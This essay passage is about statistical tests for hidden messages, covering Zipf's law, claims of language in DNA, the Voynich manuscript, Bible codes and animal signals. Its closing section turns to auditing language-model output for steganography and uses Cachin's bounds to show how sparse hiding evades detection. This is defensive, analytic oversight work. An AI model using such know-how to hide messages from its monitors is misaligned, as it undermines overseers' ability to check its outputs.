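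Random typing failed to match the real text in every comparison. The smallest discrepancy, for Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, was 36.8 standard deviations. For any distribution, the probability of a gap of d standard deviations or more is at most 1/d², which here is about 0.0007. Random typing usually produced too many different words. Its rank-frequency curve also fell in steps because many of its words are equally common, though unequal letter frequencies smoothed the steps somewhat. Ferrer-i-Cancho and Elvevåg suggested that Zipf's law might be a fundamental law of language after all.

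Their tests give convincing evidence against random typing, but they cannot show that a text means anything. If someone shuffled all the words in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the result would be gibberish, but every word would keep its frequency and rank, so all three statistics would be the same as for the original book. Niyogi and Berwick (1995), in *A Note on Zipf's Law, Natural Languages, and Noncoding DNA Regions*, describe an equivalent process, rolling a weighted die with a word on each side. If the weights are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the resulting text follows Zipf's law more closely than any real language does.

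Many other mechanisms can produce the same curve. Salge, Ay and colleagues (2015), in *Zipf's Law*, derive it from a trade-off between the cost of signals and how well they communicate, which is close to Zipf's original idea. But they warn that it isn't necessarily possible to tell afterwards which of several mechanisms produced such a law.

### "Linguistic features" in noncoding DNA

In 1994 Rosario Mantegna and colleagues, mostly physicists, applied Zipf's method to DNA. Many biologists at the time regarded much of the DNA that does not code for proteins as junk. Mantegna's group reported in *Physical Review Letters* that these noncoding stretches were statistically more like natural language than the coding ones were.

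DNA has no spaces, so the researchers had to decide what counted as a word. They moved a window along the sequence one letter at a time and counted each string that appeared in it, as Stanley and colleagues (1999) describe. A window of three letters on ATTGC gives ATT, TTG and TGC. The three-letter groups in coding DNA have a known function, but nobody knew the right length for noncoding DNA, so the researchers tried every length from three to eight. Across 40 sequences, the Zipf exponent was consistently higher for noncoding DNA than for coding DNA. Niyogi and Berwick give the averages as 0.386 for noncoding DNA, 0.286 for coding DNA and 0.57 for natural languages.

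These numbers do not obviously support the headline. Noncoding DNA is closer to coding DNA than to language, and Niyogi and Berwick complained that nobody had tested whether the differences were significant. They also passed on Noam Chomsky's observation that if you define an English "word" as any string that begins and ends with the letter e, these nonsense words fit Zipf's law better than real words do. A closer fit could therefore mean that noncoding DNA is more random and less like language than coding DNA is.

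*No Signs of Hidden Language in Noncoding DNA* (Bonhoeffer, Herz and colleagues, 1996) made the most direct criticism, which is that unequal letter frequencies are enough to make the line slope, and they are more unequal in noncoding DNA. If the four letters of DNA were equally common and independent, all words of a given length would be equally common and the Zipf exponent would be zero. But if A and T each have a frequency of 30% and C and G each have 20%, a six-letter word made only of As and Ts will be about 11 times as common as one made only of Cs and Gs, because (0.3/0.2)⁶ is 11.4.

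Bonhoeffer and colleagues took a human sequence of 180,388 letters, 98.5% of it noncoding, and generated a random sequence with the same length and letter frequencies. The two Zipf curves were very similar. The most common "words" in the real DNA were strings such as TTTTTT and AAAAAA, which are unlike "the" and "of" and can arise from ordinary errors in copying DNA. In a separate reply, *Comment on "Linguistic Features of Noncoding DNA Sequences"*, Israeloff and colleagues (1995) found the same signature in random noise whose correlations fade slowly with distance.

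The original group had compared its results with sequences whose letters were independent and equally common, and with sequences in which each letter depended only on the one before. In *Mantegna et al. Reply*, Mantegna, Buldyrev and colleagues (1996) conceded that these controls were unsatisfactory in some respects, but said that no indisputable control existed. They denied that letter frequencies could fully explain their results. In most of 15 pairs of coding and noncoding sequences with nearly the same share of C and G, the noncoding sequence was still closer to Zipf's law. However, the pairs came from different organisms, so other differences might have mattered.

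Three years later, several members of the group did a better comparison and found that the critics had been largely right. It concerned their second measure, redundancy, which is

R = 1 − H_n / 2n,

where H_n is the block entropy in bits for words of n letters and 2n is its maximum. If letters are independent, R depends only on the share of C and G. Stanley and colleagues found that this share peaks at about 40% in coding DNA from yeast and 35% in noncoding DNA. Those figures alone would give redundancies of about 1.5% and 3.3%, so noncoding DNA would look more "linguistic" even if both kinds were random. In primates the shares are about 60% and 40%. These are equally far from 50%, so the formula predicts the same redundancy for coding and noncoding DNA, and in the real primate sequences the two were practically indistinguishable.

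A much smaller difference remained when Stanley and colleagues recoded the four letters into two classes that were equally common in both kinds of DNA. They suggested that this difference may come from the many repeats in noncoding DNA. Coding and noncoding DNA therefore differ statistically, but the difference is not evidence of language.

The group was inconsistent about how much it claimed. In the 1996 reply, Mantegna and colleagues said they had never claimed to demonstrate a language in noncoding DNA, but a caption in the 1999 paper describes a straight Zipf line as "evidence for a structured language in noncoding DNA". Although the argument has been refuted, the review *Deciphering the linguistic blueprint of DNA* (2025) still cites Zipf's law and high redundancy as signs that noncoding DNA may be a "structured regulatory language".

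### The Voynich manuscript

The Voynich manuscript is a fifteenth-century book in an unknown script. Nobody has deciphered it convincingly, and some people think it is a hoax. Matlach, Janečková and Dostál (2022), in *The Voynich manuscript*, count 37,919 words, of which 8,114 are distinct. The words follow Zipf's law, but this does little to show whether the text is a hoax.

Montemurro and Zanette (2013), in *Keywords and Co-Occurrence Patterns in the Voynich Manuscript*, looked instead at where words occur. In a book on several subjects, words such as "and" appear throughout, while words tied to one subject bunch together. They divided the text into equal parts and calculated how much each word reveals about the part it came from. With four parts, a word that occurs often but only in one part provides 2 bits of information, and a word spread evenly over all four provides none. Chance inflates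 this measure, a mutual information, when words are rare, so they subtracted its average value for versions of the text with all the words shuffled.

Montemurro and Zanette repeated the calculation for parts of different lengths. The information in the Voynich text was greatest for parts of 807 words. The peak was at about 600 to 800 words for books in English, Latin and Chinese, and at quite different lengths for yeast DNA and a Fortran program. The Voynich text had slightly more information, in bits per word, than the English book, Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. The manuscript's herbal and pharmacological sections, both full of plant drawings, had the most similar vocabularies. They concluded that the evidence severely limited the hoax hypothesis and suggested a genuine linguistic structure.

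This is better evidence than Zipf's law, because it would disappear if someone shuffled the words. But the comparison is weak, because the study used one book for each language and included no meaningless text written by a person. Shuffling the entire text is a good correction for rare words but a very poor model of a hoax. A hoaxer working for months would have habits, get bored and change their mind, so they would not scatter every word evenly over the whole book.

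Torsten Timm and Andreas Schinner proposed a more realistic method of hoaxing in *A possible generating algorithm of the Voynich manuscript* (2020). They suggest that the scribe wrote most words by copying an earlier word, often one still in view, and changing it slightly, which would require no tools. Their program for generating text this way produces output that obeys Zipf's law and reproduces other well-known statistics of the manuscript. Copying from nearby text would also make words cluster, because a recently used word is more likely to be copied again, while one no longer in view may not return for many pages.

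Copying also offers a simple explanation for why words that tend to occur in the same sections of the manuscript look alike, such as "chol" and "chor", or "chedy" and "shedy". If the scribe was copying words with small changes, lookalikes would occur together whether or not they meant anything. Montemurro and Zanette, who found this pattern, took it to mean that the script links a word's form closely to its meaning, as they say Chinese and Egyptian hieroglyphs do.

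A writer can produce text that follows Zipf's law without knowing the law, as Miller's monkey shows. This undercuts Montemurro and Zanette's argument that a hoaxer could hardly have faked the law centuries before anyone discovered it. They more reasonably demanded that supporters of the hoax hypothesis explain in detail how the structure arose, and the copying model is a serious attempt to do so.

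For *Gibberish after all?* (2022), Daniel Gaskell and Claire Bowern asked volunteers to write meaningless text, then compared it with the Voynich manuscript and with meaningful writing. People are bad at writing randomly because they repeat themselves and fall into habits, and the manuscript was statistically similar to the volunteers' gibberish. The volunteers wrote only short pieces, however, so the experiment is a weak test of patterns that extend over hundreds or thousands of words.

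These results do not show that the manuscript is meaningless. In *The Naibbe cipher* (2025), Michael Greshko described a way to encrypt Latin or Italian by hand with fifteenth-century materials. The writer breaks the text into single letters and pairs of letters, then replaces each with a whole Voynich-like word from one of several tables, using dice and playing cards to make the random choices. The encrypted text has many of the manuscript's statistical properties at once, and a reader with the tables can decipher it. Greshko presents this as proof that a cipher is possible, but does not claim that the scribe used this one. The properties that the encrypted text shares with the output of Timm and Schinner's program cannot be used to tell whether the manuscript is a cipher or the work of a copying scribe.

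### Choosing what to shuffle

Ferrer i Cancho and Solé (2002) note in *Zipf's Law and Random Texts* that researchers generally regard random texts as null hypotheses rather than models in the strict sense. But researchers learn very little from rejecting a null hypothesis that nobody believed. A useful null model includes every ordinary process that might produce the pattern and leaves out only the message.

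One way to get closer to this is to shuffle the data while preserving its known structure. A text like the Voynich manuscript could be shuffled in several ways.

| Null model | What it preserves | What a text shows by beating it |
|---|---|---|
| Random typing | Letter frequencies | Its vocabulary is not made of random strings |
| Shuffling all the words | The frequency of every word | Words are not placed at random |
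| Shuffling words within each page | The words on every page | Word order within pages is not random |
| Copying with small changes | Roughly, the bunching and the lookalike words | This kind of copying does not explain the text |

Shuffling words within pages would hardly change the result at 807 words, since the manuscript has only about 200 words to a page. The bunching therefore depends on which words the scribe put on which pages, and provides no evidence of sentences. Mantegna and colleagues ran a similar test on a yeast chromosome, cutting it into pieces of 12 letters and shuffling them. This destroyed the correlations over long distances but changed the Zipf curve much less, so the curve mostly reflected local structure.

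A null model that preserves too much may also preserve the message, and the test will then detect nothing. For example, shuffling words within each page would miss a message carried only by which words appear on which page. The researcher has to specify in advance which feature of the text might carry the message, then shuffle that feature while holding the rest fixed.

### Rabbis in the Book of Genesis

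The Bible codes result was spurious even though the shuffling was good. In *Equidistant Letter Sequences in the Book of Genesis* (*Statistical Science*, 1994), Doron Witztum, Eliyahu Rips and Yoav Rosenberg reported that the Hebrew text of Genesis hides the names of famous rabbis near their dates of birth or death. The rabbis lived many centuries after the book was written.

Letters at equal intervals spell out the names. In "the cat sat at home", for example, every sixth letter from the h in "the" spells "ham". Genesis has about 78,000 letters, and if all 22 Hebrew letters were equally common, any given five-letter string would appear at equal intervals about 300 times, counting sequences that run backwards. Finding a name is therefore not evidence of a hidden message. Witztum and colleagues instead measured whether the names of each rabbi appeared unusually close to that rabbi's own dates.

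Their main test used 32 rabbis. They reassigned the dates among the rabbis at random 999,999 times and ranked the true assignment among the million. They combined the distances into a single score in four ways, and the true assignment's best rank was fourth. Correcting for the use of four scores gives a p-value of 0.000016. They found no such effect in part of a Hebrew translation of *War and Peace*.

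This null model is hard to fault because it preserves the text of Genesis, the spellings of the names and the dates, and breaks only the link between each rabbi and the right date. No feature of Hebrew, such as unequal letter frequencies, could therefore favour the correct pairings.

In *Solving the Bible Code Puzzle* (1999), published in the same journal, Brendan McKay, Dror Bar-Natan, Maya Bar-Hillel and Gil Kalai traced the problem to how much freedom there was in choosing the names. A medieval rabbi might be known by a personal name, a surname, an acronym or the title of a book, often with several possible Hebrew spellings. No fixed rule determined which of these belonged on the list.

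If someone includes a spelling because it lies near the right date, or leaves one out because it does not, the true assignment will score well. The shuffled ones have no such advantage, because nobody picked the spellings to suit them. A few choices can be enough, since ten optional spellings allow 1,024 different lists. McKay and colleagues used the same freedom to compile a list of names that gave a similarly impressive result in *War and Peace*. They also varied many of the other decisions in the original experiment, such as how to write the dates and how to measure distance, and most changes weakened the result. If the original decisions had been made independently of the result, changes should have strengthened it about as often as they weakened it.

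### Fixing the analysis in advance

Witztum and colleagues worked out their method on a list of 34 rabbis, then tested it on a second list. Using fresh data appeared to protect them, but compiling the second list meant choosing names and spellings again. A researcher who wants this protection has to fix the data as well as the formula. Someone who cannot see the results should write down the rule for choosing names, apply it and hand over the finished list before anyone runs the test.

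Researchers had the same freedom in the other cases, though it is less obvious. Mantegna's group could choose how long a "word" of DNA was. Researchers who study the Voynich manuscript have to decide which strokes count as one letter, and Montemurro and Zanette moved about a dozen scattered leaves into the sections that the drawings on those leaves suggested. There is no sign that such choices created the result in either case. A researcher who cannot fix a choice in advance can at least repeat the analysis for every reasonable alternative and publish all the results.

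Choosing the analysis in advance would not have made the claims about DNA or the Voynich manuscript valid. A researcher could preregister the Zipf exponent or the 807-word measurement and get the same result from a new sample, because the unequal letter frequencies and the scribe's copying habits would still be present. Replication repeats the error when the null model is wrong. If an effect instead comes from choices made after seeing the data, it should disappear when a new sample is tested under fixed rules. McKay and colleagues reported that all of their own new experiments on Genesis failed to find the effect.

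## What shows that an animal signal carries information?

Since the 1980s, biologists have applied Zipf's law and related statistics to the calls of birds, dolphins, whales and apes. Unlike people who study the Voynich manuscript, they can observe living senders and receivers. They can note what an animal is doing when it calls, then play the call to other animals and watch how they react.

Language-like structure is weak evidence that sounds carry information. A link between the sounds and the caller's situation is stronger evidence. The evidence is strongest when an experimenter changes the signal and the listeners then behave differently. People could interpret the honeybee's dance by the 1940s, but it took much longer to show that other bees use the information in it.

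### Dolphin whistles and dice

McCowan and colleagues (1999), in *Quantitative tools for comparing animal communication systems*, plotted how often bottlenose dolphins used each type of whistle, as Zipf had done for words. To define the types, they used a computer to group whistles whose pitch rose and fell in similar ways. Nobody knows whether dolphins sort whistles the same way.

The whistles of adult dolphins gave a slope of −0.95, close to the −1 of human words. Infant dolphins' whistles gave −0.8, and the "chuck" calls of adult squirrel monkeys gave about −0.6 at most. In *Information Theory Applied to Animal Communication Systems* (2004), Hanser, Doyle, McCowan and colleagues took this as a sign that dolphins have a more complex communication system than squirrel monkeys. They proposed the same plot as a first check on any radio signal from an extraterrestrial civilisation.

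In *The use of Zipf's law in animal communication analysis*, Suzuki, Buck and Tyack (2005) objected that rolling a die can produce the same line, as Miller's typing monkey does. They argued that a researcher needs independent information about a source to conclude anything about its linguistic complexity from the slope.

Hanser and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They noted that a plot of single die throws together with runs of two, three and four throws also approaches a slope of −1. Too small a sample can also make a system look more complex than it is. They still recommended the slope as a preliminary check before measuring how far each signal depends on earlier ones.

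### Cutting up whale song

Male humpback whales learn their songs from one another. They combine moans, grunts and other sounds into phrases, repeat a phrase to make a theme, and string several themes into a song. In 2025, Inbal Arnon, Simon Kirby, Ellen Garland and colleagues reported in *Science* that these songs follow Zipf's law.

The Hebrew University's *Whale Song Has Structure Similar to Human Language* (2025) divides eight years of whale song recordings from New Caledonia into units with a method that babies seem to use to find words in speech. Within a word, each sound is fairly predictable from the one before, while the first sound of the next word is harder to predict. Suppose a grunt follows a moan 90% of the time, but a shriek follows a grunt only 15% of the time. In the sequence moan, grunt, shriek, the method would put a boundary before the shriek.

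The frequencies of the resulting units closely followed Zipf's law, and the more common units tended to be shorter. The researchers also shuffled the sounds 1,000 times, and Scientific American's *Whale Songs Obey Basic Rules of Human Languages* reports that the shuffled versions did not come close to matching. This helps show that the cutting method does not create the pattern out of just any sequence. Shuffling is a weak null model for testing anything more, because biologists already knew that humpbacks repeat their phrases, and a meaningless tune with a chorus would probably also match better than its shuffled versions.

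The whale researchers do not claim to have found meaning. Garland said that whale song "is not a language" and that nobody knows whether the whales notice the units. She thinks a whole song clearly conveys something, but that its "words" do not seem to mean anything separately. The team thinks sequences with a Zipf-like distribution are easier to learn, so the distribution should develop wherever animals learn long sequences from one another. Scientific American's *Birdsong follows a fundamental law of human language* reports the same law in Bengalese finches, which also learn their songs.

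Experiments with people make the team's account of whale song more plausible. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language* (2024), volunteers passed meaningless sequences from person to person in a memory game, and the sequences came to have statistics much like those of language. *Cultural Transmission Promotes the Emergence of Statistical Properties That Support Language Learning* (2025) reports that the more common units in such sequences tended to be shorter. The correlation between frequency and length averaged −0.31, about the same as in natural languages, even though the volunteers were only copying and had nothing to communicate. These results also make the statistics less useful as evidence of a message.

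Mason Youngblood tested two other regularities in whales. Menzerath's law holds that longer sequences have shorter parts. For example, long words have short syllables. Zipf's law of abbreviation holds that common elements are shorter than rare ones, as "the" is shorter than "rhinoceros". Eisenstadt and Beckwith summarise the results in *Whale song has remarkable similarities to human speech in terms of efficiency*. The data covered 65,511 sequences from 16 species, along with 51 human languages. Eleven species followed Menzerath's law at least as strongly as human speech does. Killer whales, North Pacific right whales and three small dolphin species did not. Youngblood could test the law of abbreviation in just five species, because the test requires sounds that have already been sorted into types. Of those five, only humpback and blue whales followed it.

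Youngblood interprets both laws as signs of efficiency, since shorter sounds save animals time and energy. That doesn't support the idea that the sounds have meanings. In a commentary on the humpback paper, Youngblood and Andrew Whiten suggested comparing whale song with music instead of language. The whale biologist Shane Gero, who worked on neither study, asked in National Geographic's *What the science of baby-speak can tell us about whale songs* whether "linguistic laws" might simply be biological ones.

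### Results that depend on the unit

Like the physicists who looked for words in DNA, a biologist has to decide where one animal signal ends. The biologist also has to decide which signals belong to the same type, and these decisions can reverse a result.

For *Brevity is not a universal in animal communication*, Clink, Ahmad and Klinck (2020) recorded the morning solos of 13 male gibbons in Borneo. They marked 17,392 notes and divided them into 2,363 phrases, starting a new phrase after every silence of two seconds or more. A clustering program then sorted each male's phrases into about 13 types on average.

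The notes followed Menzerath's law. When a phrase had twice as many notes, the notes were about 23% shorter. But the phrases contradicted the law of abbreviation, which predicts that more common units are shorter. A phrase type that a male used twice as often was about 31% longer. An earlier study of crested gibbons had found that their most common notes were the shortest, so the law seems to hold for notes and fail for phrases, though the comparison is weaker because the two studies were of different species. Black-capped chickadees, small North American songbirds, show the reverse pattern, since whole bouts of calling follow the law but single call types do not.

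The gibbons' phrase types were also far from distinct, averaging 0.24 on a scale from 0 (neighbouring groups merge) to 1 (groups are perfectly separate). With other settings, the same program found only about six types per male. This did not change the result here, but it could in another study.

In *Language-like efficiency and structure in house finch song*, Youngblood (2024) measured how much such settings matter, using 2,724 songs by 331 house finches from around New York. Youngblood sorted the songs' syllables into types at three levels of detail, then fitted Zipf's law and Benoit Mandelbrot's more flexible version, which adds a constant to each rank. The table gives the fit (R²), where 1 is perfect and human languages usually score above 0.8.

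| Number of syllable types | Zipf's law | Mandelbrot's version |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 0.945 | 0.995 |
| 596 | 0.777 | 0.995 |
| 1,646 | 0.523 | 0.995 |

Finch syllables follow Zipf's law when they are grouped into 114 types, but not when they are split into 1,646. Mandelbrot's version of the law fits at all three levels of grouping, but its extra constant makes it easier to fit to any falling curve. The law of abbreviation does better, since the more common syllables are shorter at all three levels.

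### Limits of breath and muscle

Even a result that holds for every choice of unit may come from a physical limit of the animal's body. A bird that can sing for only two seconds can fit in ten syllables of 200 milliseconds or twenty of 100 milliseconds, but not twenty of 200. Such a limit will make syllables shorter in songs that have more of them, whatever the song is for.

Youngblood tested this with a model devised by Logan James and colleagues. For each real song, a computer drew syllables at random from the whole population until they lasted about as long as the song. These artificial songs also followed Menzerath's law, but the real songs followed it more strongly. The two estimated ranges overlapped by only 3.5%, so the time limit probably does not fully explain the pattern. Youngblood considers the extra strength a sign of pressure for efficiency, but warns that Zipf-like patterns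 alone cannot show even that. Torre, Dębowski and Hernández-Fernández (2021), in *Can Menzerath's law be a criterion of complexity in communication?*, showed mathematically that random typing also follows Menzerath's law.

The laws often fail in primates that are plainly communicating, which is evidence against treating them as a mark of communication. Clink and Lau (2020), in *Adherence to Menzerath's Law is the exception (not the rule)*, analysed 103,406 notes from 292 tarsiers, titi monkeys and gibbons, all of which sing duets that carry over long distances. Only four of the eight call types followed Menzerath's law. In two of the others, longer calls had slightly longer notes.

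Even where the law held, the number of notes in a call and each note's position in it explained only 4% to 9% of the variation in note length. In titi monkeys' chirps and male gibbons' solos, the notes also became shorter as the call went on, as Clink and Lau would expect if the animals were running short of breath.

Chimpanzee gestures are a similar case. In *Variable expression of linguistic laws in ape gesture*, Safryghin, Cross and colleagues (2022) timed 560 gestures that 16 wild males used to solicit sex. The common gestures were no shorter than the rare ones. Gestures were shorter in longer sequences, but one male, Duane, made 290 of the 560 gestures, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers excluded him. The remaining 270 gestures may have been too few to detect a real effect. Either way, a female approaching a gesturing male is better evidence of communication than the length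 of his gestures.

### Whistles in context

Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan (2009), in *A Law of Word Meaning in Dolphin Whistle Types*, answered the argument about dice by looking at what dolphins were doing when they whistled. If whistles depend on context, they cannot come from die rolls that are independent of it. Observers had recorded the context of each whistle by 17 captive dolphins, using 15 categories such as swimming with the mother, playing with an object or facing the orcas in the next pool.

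Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan tested all 1,740 combinations of 116 whistle types and 15 contexts. The whistle was significantly more common than expected in 51 combinations and significantly rarer in seven. With a threshold of 5%, chance alone could produce up to 87 positive results. The number due to chance is probably much lower, because many whistle types were too rare to reach significance in most contexts, but the 51 combinations alone do not establish a link between whistles and contexts.

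The better evidence is that one combination of whistle and context was significant in four different dolphins. If every dolphin had acquired its combinations at random, this would happen about seven times in 100,000. But that null model gives all 1,740 combinations the same chance. Dolphins in the same group might share a few common whistles and spend most of their time in the same few contexts, which would make their combinations match more often than the model predicts.

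The more common whistle types were also linked to more contexts, just as common words have more dictionary meanings. But sample size could also explain this result. A common whistle provides more data for each test, so more of its links will reach significance, even if it is no more versatile than a rare one.

Ferrer-i-Cancho and McCowan described successful communication between dolphins as "supported but not proven" by their findings. Dolphins might agree in their use of whistles because they imitate each other, with no aim of communicating. A dolphin that makes a particular whistle while playing might also be unable to infer, on hearing it, that another dolphin is playing. Stronger evidence would require testing the dolphins that hear the whistles.

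### Playing a call back

In a playback experiment, a researcher plays a recorded signal from a hidden loudspeaker and watches what the listeners do. This helps isolate the signal's effect, because a natural call almost always comes with something else that could cause the reaction. A monkey that runs up a tree after a leopard alarm might have seen the leopard, or might be copying other monkeys.

The classic case is the vervet monkey. In the 1960s Thomas Struhsaker noticed that vervets in Kenya gave different alarm calls to leopards, eagles and snakes. They ran into trees after the leopard call, looked up or hid in bushes after the eagle call, and looked down at the ground after the snake call. Each reaction suits the predator, but Struhsaker had only observed a correlation between the calls and the reactions.

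In a study published in 1980, Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler tested whether vervet monkeys in Amboseli National Park could tell from an alarm call alone which kind of predator was near. They recorded alarms from known individuals and played them from a hidden loudspeaker near the group when no predator was around. They filmed the monkeys for ten seconds before and after each call. The monkeys reacted much as they had to natural alarms, running into trees for leopard calls, looking up for eagle calls and looking down for snake calls. Since no predator was present, the differences in their reactions had to come from the sound of the calls.

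Seyfarth and colleagues also varied the length and loudness of the recordings, in case the calls were only a general sign of alarm, with longer or louder calls causing more panic. These changes had little effect on the kind of reaction, which still depended on the type of call.

Critics have mostly accepted the experiment but disputed what the calls mean. A listener that climbs a tree might understand "leopard", "climb a tree" or nothing that translates into words. In 2015 Tabitha Price and colleagues, including Cheney and Seyfarth, reported that the alarm types differ in sound, but that vervets also give very similar calls during fights. The calls are therefore less specific than the textbook version suggests, and listeners may need context to tell what caused a call. The experiment still shows that the type of call changes what listeners do.

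A test of structure, such as checking for Zipf's law, can miss information that experiments with the animals reveal. Black-capped chickadees' calls do not follow Zipf's law, although those of the closely related Carolina chickadee do. Yet Freeberg and Lucas (2012) cite a series of experiments suggesting that the mix of notes in chickadee calls carries messages. In one, Christopher Templeton and colleagues showed black-capped chickadees 15 species of live predator. The birds' calls varied with the predator's size, and small predators, which are more dangerous to a chickadee, drew more of the "dee" notes at the end. When the researchers played the calls to other chickadees, the calls recorded near small predators caused more intense mobbing.

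African elephants are a less settled case. In 2024 Michael Pardo, George Wittemyer and colleagues reported that elephants address one another with something like names. They analysed 469 rumbles for which they knew both the caller and the addressee. A computer model identified the right addressee from the sound 27.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for a control with meaningless data.

This correlation with context could have other explanations. A mother may sound different when she calls her calf than when she greets her sister, without naming either. The researchers therefore played recordings to 17 elephants. Each heard one rumble originally addressed to it and another that the same caller had addressed to a different elephant. The elephants approached the loudspeaker and called back more quickly when the rumble had been addressed to them.

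The playback shows that elephants can hear a difference between calls, but not that the difference is a name. An elephant might instead recognise the tone a relative usually takes with it. The researchers could not find which part of a rumble holds the supposed name, so they could not swap names while keeping the rest of the call the same. The evidence that different callers use the same name for the same elephant was also weak, and names are normally shared between callers. The vervet experiment was more convincing because different calls produced different kinds of reaction and its researchers could vary other features of the call separately.

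### Do bees read the dance?

The Austrian zoologist Karl von Frisch worked out what the honeybee's waggle dance means in the 1940s. A bee that has found good food returns to the hive and dances on the vertical comb. She runs forward while shaking her body from side to side, circles back and repeats the run. The angle between her run and straight up matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the run lasts longer when the food is further away, by very roughly one second per kilometre. If she runs for half a second at 40 degrees to the right of vertical, the food is about 500 metres away, 40 degrees to the right of the sun.

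A person can find the food by measuring a honeybee's dance with a stopwatch and a protractor. The dance therefore carries information in the strict sense of mutual information, and nobody seriously disputed this. But in 1967 Adrian Wenner, Patrick Wells and Dennis Johnson began to dispute whether bees used that information. They argued that bees recruited by a dancer find the food by smell. A dancer carries the scent of the flowers back to the hive, and recruits could then leave and search downwind for that scent until they found it.

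In one experiment by Wenner and Wells, many recruits arrived at a site marked with a scent that the hive's foragers had collected the day before, although no forager was visiting that site. Few arrived at the unscented feeders for which bees were dancing. They also pointed out that recruits take much longer to arrive than a direct flight would require. Von Frisch's experiments had not fully ruled out smell, since his recruits often arrived at scented stations in the direction of the real food.

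A convincing answer required separating the message of the dance from the location of the food, and James Gould found a way to do this in the 1970s. Bees treat a bright lamp in the hive as the sun and measure the angle of the dance from the lamp instead of from vertical. Bees have three small extra eyes on top of the head, and a bee with these painted over is much less sensitive to light. Gould painted over the extra eyes of the foragers only and set the lamp at a brightness that the other bees would respond to but the foragers would not.

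The dancers and their followers were now using different codes. Suppose the food was 60 degrees to the right of the sun and the lamp was 40 degrees to the right of vertical. The dancer, ignoring the lamp, would run 60 degrees to the right of vertical. Her followers would measure from the lamp and read 20 degrees. If they used the dance, they should fly to the wrong place, which Gould could choose by moving the lamp.

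Gould set out feeding stations in several directions and counted the arrivals. Most recruits went to the stations that the misread dance indicated, and they changed direction when he moved the lamp. The smell on the dancers cannot explain this, because moving the lamp did not change the smell. Gould thought that recruits could follow the dance or search by smell, and that Wenner and Wells's feeding methods had encouraged them to search by smell. He did not conclude that Wenner and Wells had reported their results wrongly.

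A mechanical bee let researchers control the dance more directly. In 1989, Axel Michelsen and colleagues described a brass model coated in beeswax, with a piece of razor blade for wings. A computer moved it through the dance, and a thin tube gave drops of scented sugar water to the bees that followed it. The model had never visited any food, so it could not have brought back the smell of a particular place. It recruited far fewer bees than a live dancer, but most of them went in the direction it indicated. When the researchers programmed a new direction or distance, the recruits' destinations changed accordingly.

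Michelsen's group could also test which part of the movement carried the message. In a normal dance, the waggling run and the overall figure-of-eight path point the same way. When the group made the model's run and path point in different directions, the bees followed the direction indicated by the run. The model worked only if it both waggled and vibrated its wings. Watching ordinary dances could not have separated these features, because they occur together in a live bee.

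Neither Gould nor Michelsen could see what the recruits did between the hive and the feeding station. In 2005, Joe Riley, Randolf Menzel and colleagues tracked recruits in flight with harmonic radar, which detects a tiny transponder glued to a bee's back. The dancers had been visiting an unscented feeder 200 metres east of the hive. Most of the recruits flew almost straight to the area around it, correcting for the wind.

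The researchers also caught some recruits as they left the hive and released them up to about 250 metres away. These bees flew the direction and distance that the dance had given, as if starting from the hive, and ended up where there was no food. A bee following a scent should have flown towards the feeder from wherever she was released.

Wenner and Wells were still right that smell guides part of the journey. Of the 19 recruits that Riley's group tracked from the hive, only two found the feeder. The others reached the right area and then searched in loops. The dance is not precise enough to lead a bee to a single dish, and she would normally use the smell of the flowers for the last few metres.

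Bees that can read the dance often ignore it. In 2008 Christoph Grüter, Sol Balbuena and Walter Farina studied foragers that already knew a feeder with the same scent as the food a dancer was advertising elsewhere. After following the dance, 93% returned to the feeder they knew.

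## Can AI text be tested against what the model normally writes?

An auditor of a language model can often collect text without a hidden message by running the model on ordinary prompts, whereas a biologist cannot ask a whale for songs without a message. An auditor who has the model itself can calculate the reference distribution instead of approximating it with shuffled words or random typing. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one they calculate a probability for every token in their vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a text gives the probability that the model would write that text.

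Tests against the model's normal output distribution work well when the auditor also knows how the sender hides messages. An auditor who doesn't know can usually show only that the output has changed, and some hidden messages do not change the distribution at all.

### Relative entropy

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a choice between two known distributions. Let P(x) be the probability of a text x from a sender that hides nothing, and Q(x) its probability from a sender that hides a message. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the auditor should rank texts by the ratio of the two. The average of the logarithm of this ratio over innocent texts is the relative entropy:

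D = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x)).

D measures, in bits, how strongly an innocent text supports the innocent explanation on average. It is zero only if P and Q are identical.

Suppose each message contains one free choice between two equally good words. An innocent model picks each word half the time, but a sender picks the first one 56% of the time. D is then 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.56) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.44), or about 0.01 bits per message.

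Cachin also uses a standard result that processing a text cannot increase D. Any statistic calculated from the text, such as a Zipf exponent or a conditional entropy, may lose evidence but cannot add any. The likelihood-ratio test avoids this loss, but it requires both P and Q. An auditor with a copy of the model has P but must guess Q, and a test designed for one way of hiding messages may have no power against another.

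### How often a message must escape

The auditor's verdict is itself a statistic, with only two values, so its relative entropy cannot exceed that of the text. Let α be the false positive rate and β the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall. This gives Cachin's bound:

α log₂ (α / (1 − β)) + (1 − α) log₂ ((1 − α) / β) ≤ D.

If the auditor allows no false positives, α is zero and the bound simplifies to β ≥ 2^−D. D adds up across independent messages. At 0.01 bits per message, 100 messages total 1 bit, and the auditor will miss the sender at least half the time. After 1,000 messages the total is 10 bits, and the lowest possible miss rate is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.001. Allowing a false positive rate of 1% lowers these limits only slightly, to about 0.47 and 0.0009.

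Real tests can do much worse than the bound. In the example with two words, an innocent model could make any series of choices by chance, so an auditor who accepts no false alarms can never raise the alarm. With a false positive rate of 1%, the best possible test, which counts how often the first word appears, would miss the sender about 87% of the time after 100 messages and 7% after 1,000. Cachin cites Stein's lemma, which implies that in the long run each extra message multiplies the best test's miss rate by about 2^−D at any fixed false positive rate.

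These figures assume that the sender hides something in every message or in none. A sender that hid something in one message out of ten would pick the first word 50.6% of the time overall. D would fall to about a hundredth of its earlier value, so the auditor would need about 100 times as many messages.

D also depends on what else the auditor knows. It is zero for an auditor who does not know which files record a default, because the lender's word counts then look like coin tosses, but about 0.21 bits per summary for an auditor who does know. Cachin's model allows for this by letting both distributions depend on outside circumstances, such as the news or the weather. For a language model, the most important circumstance is usually the prompt.

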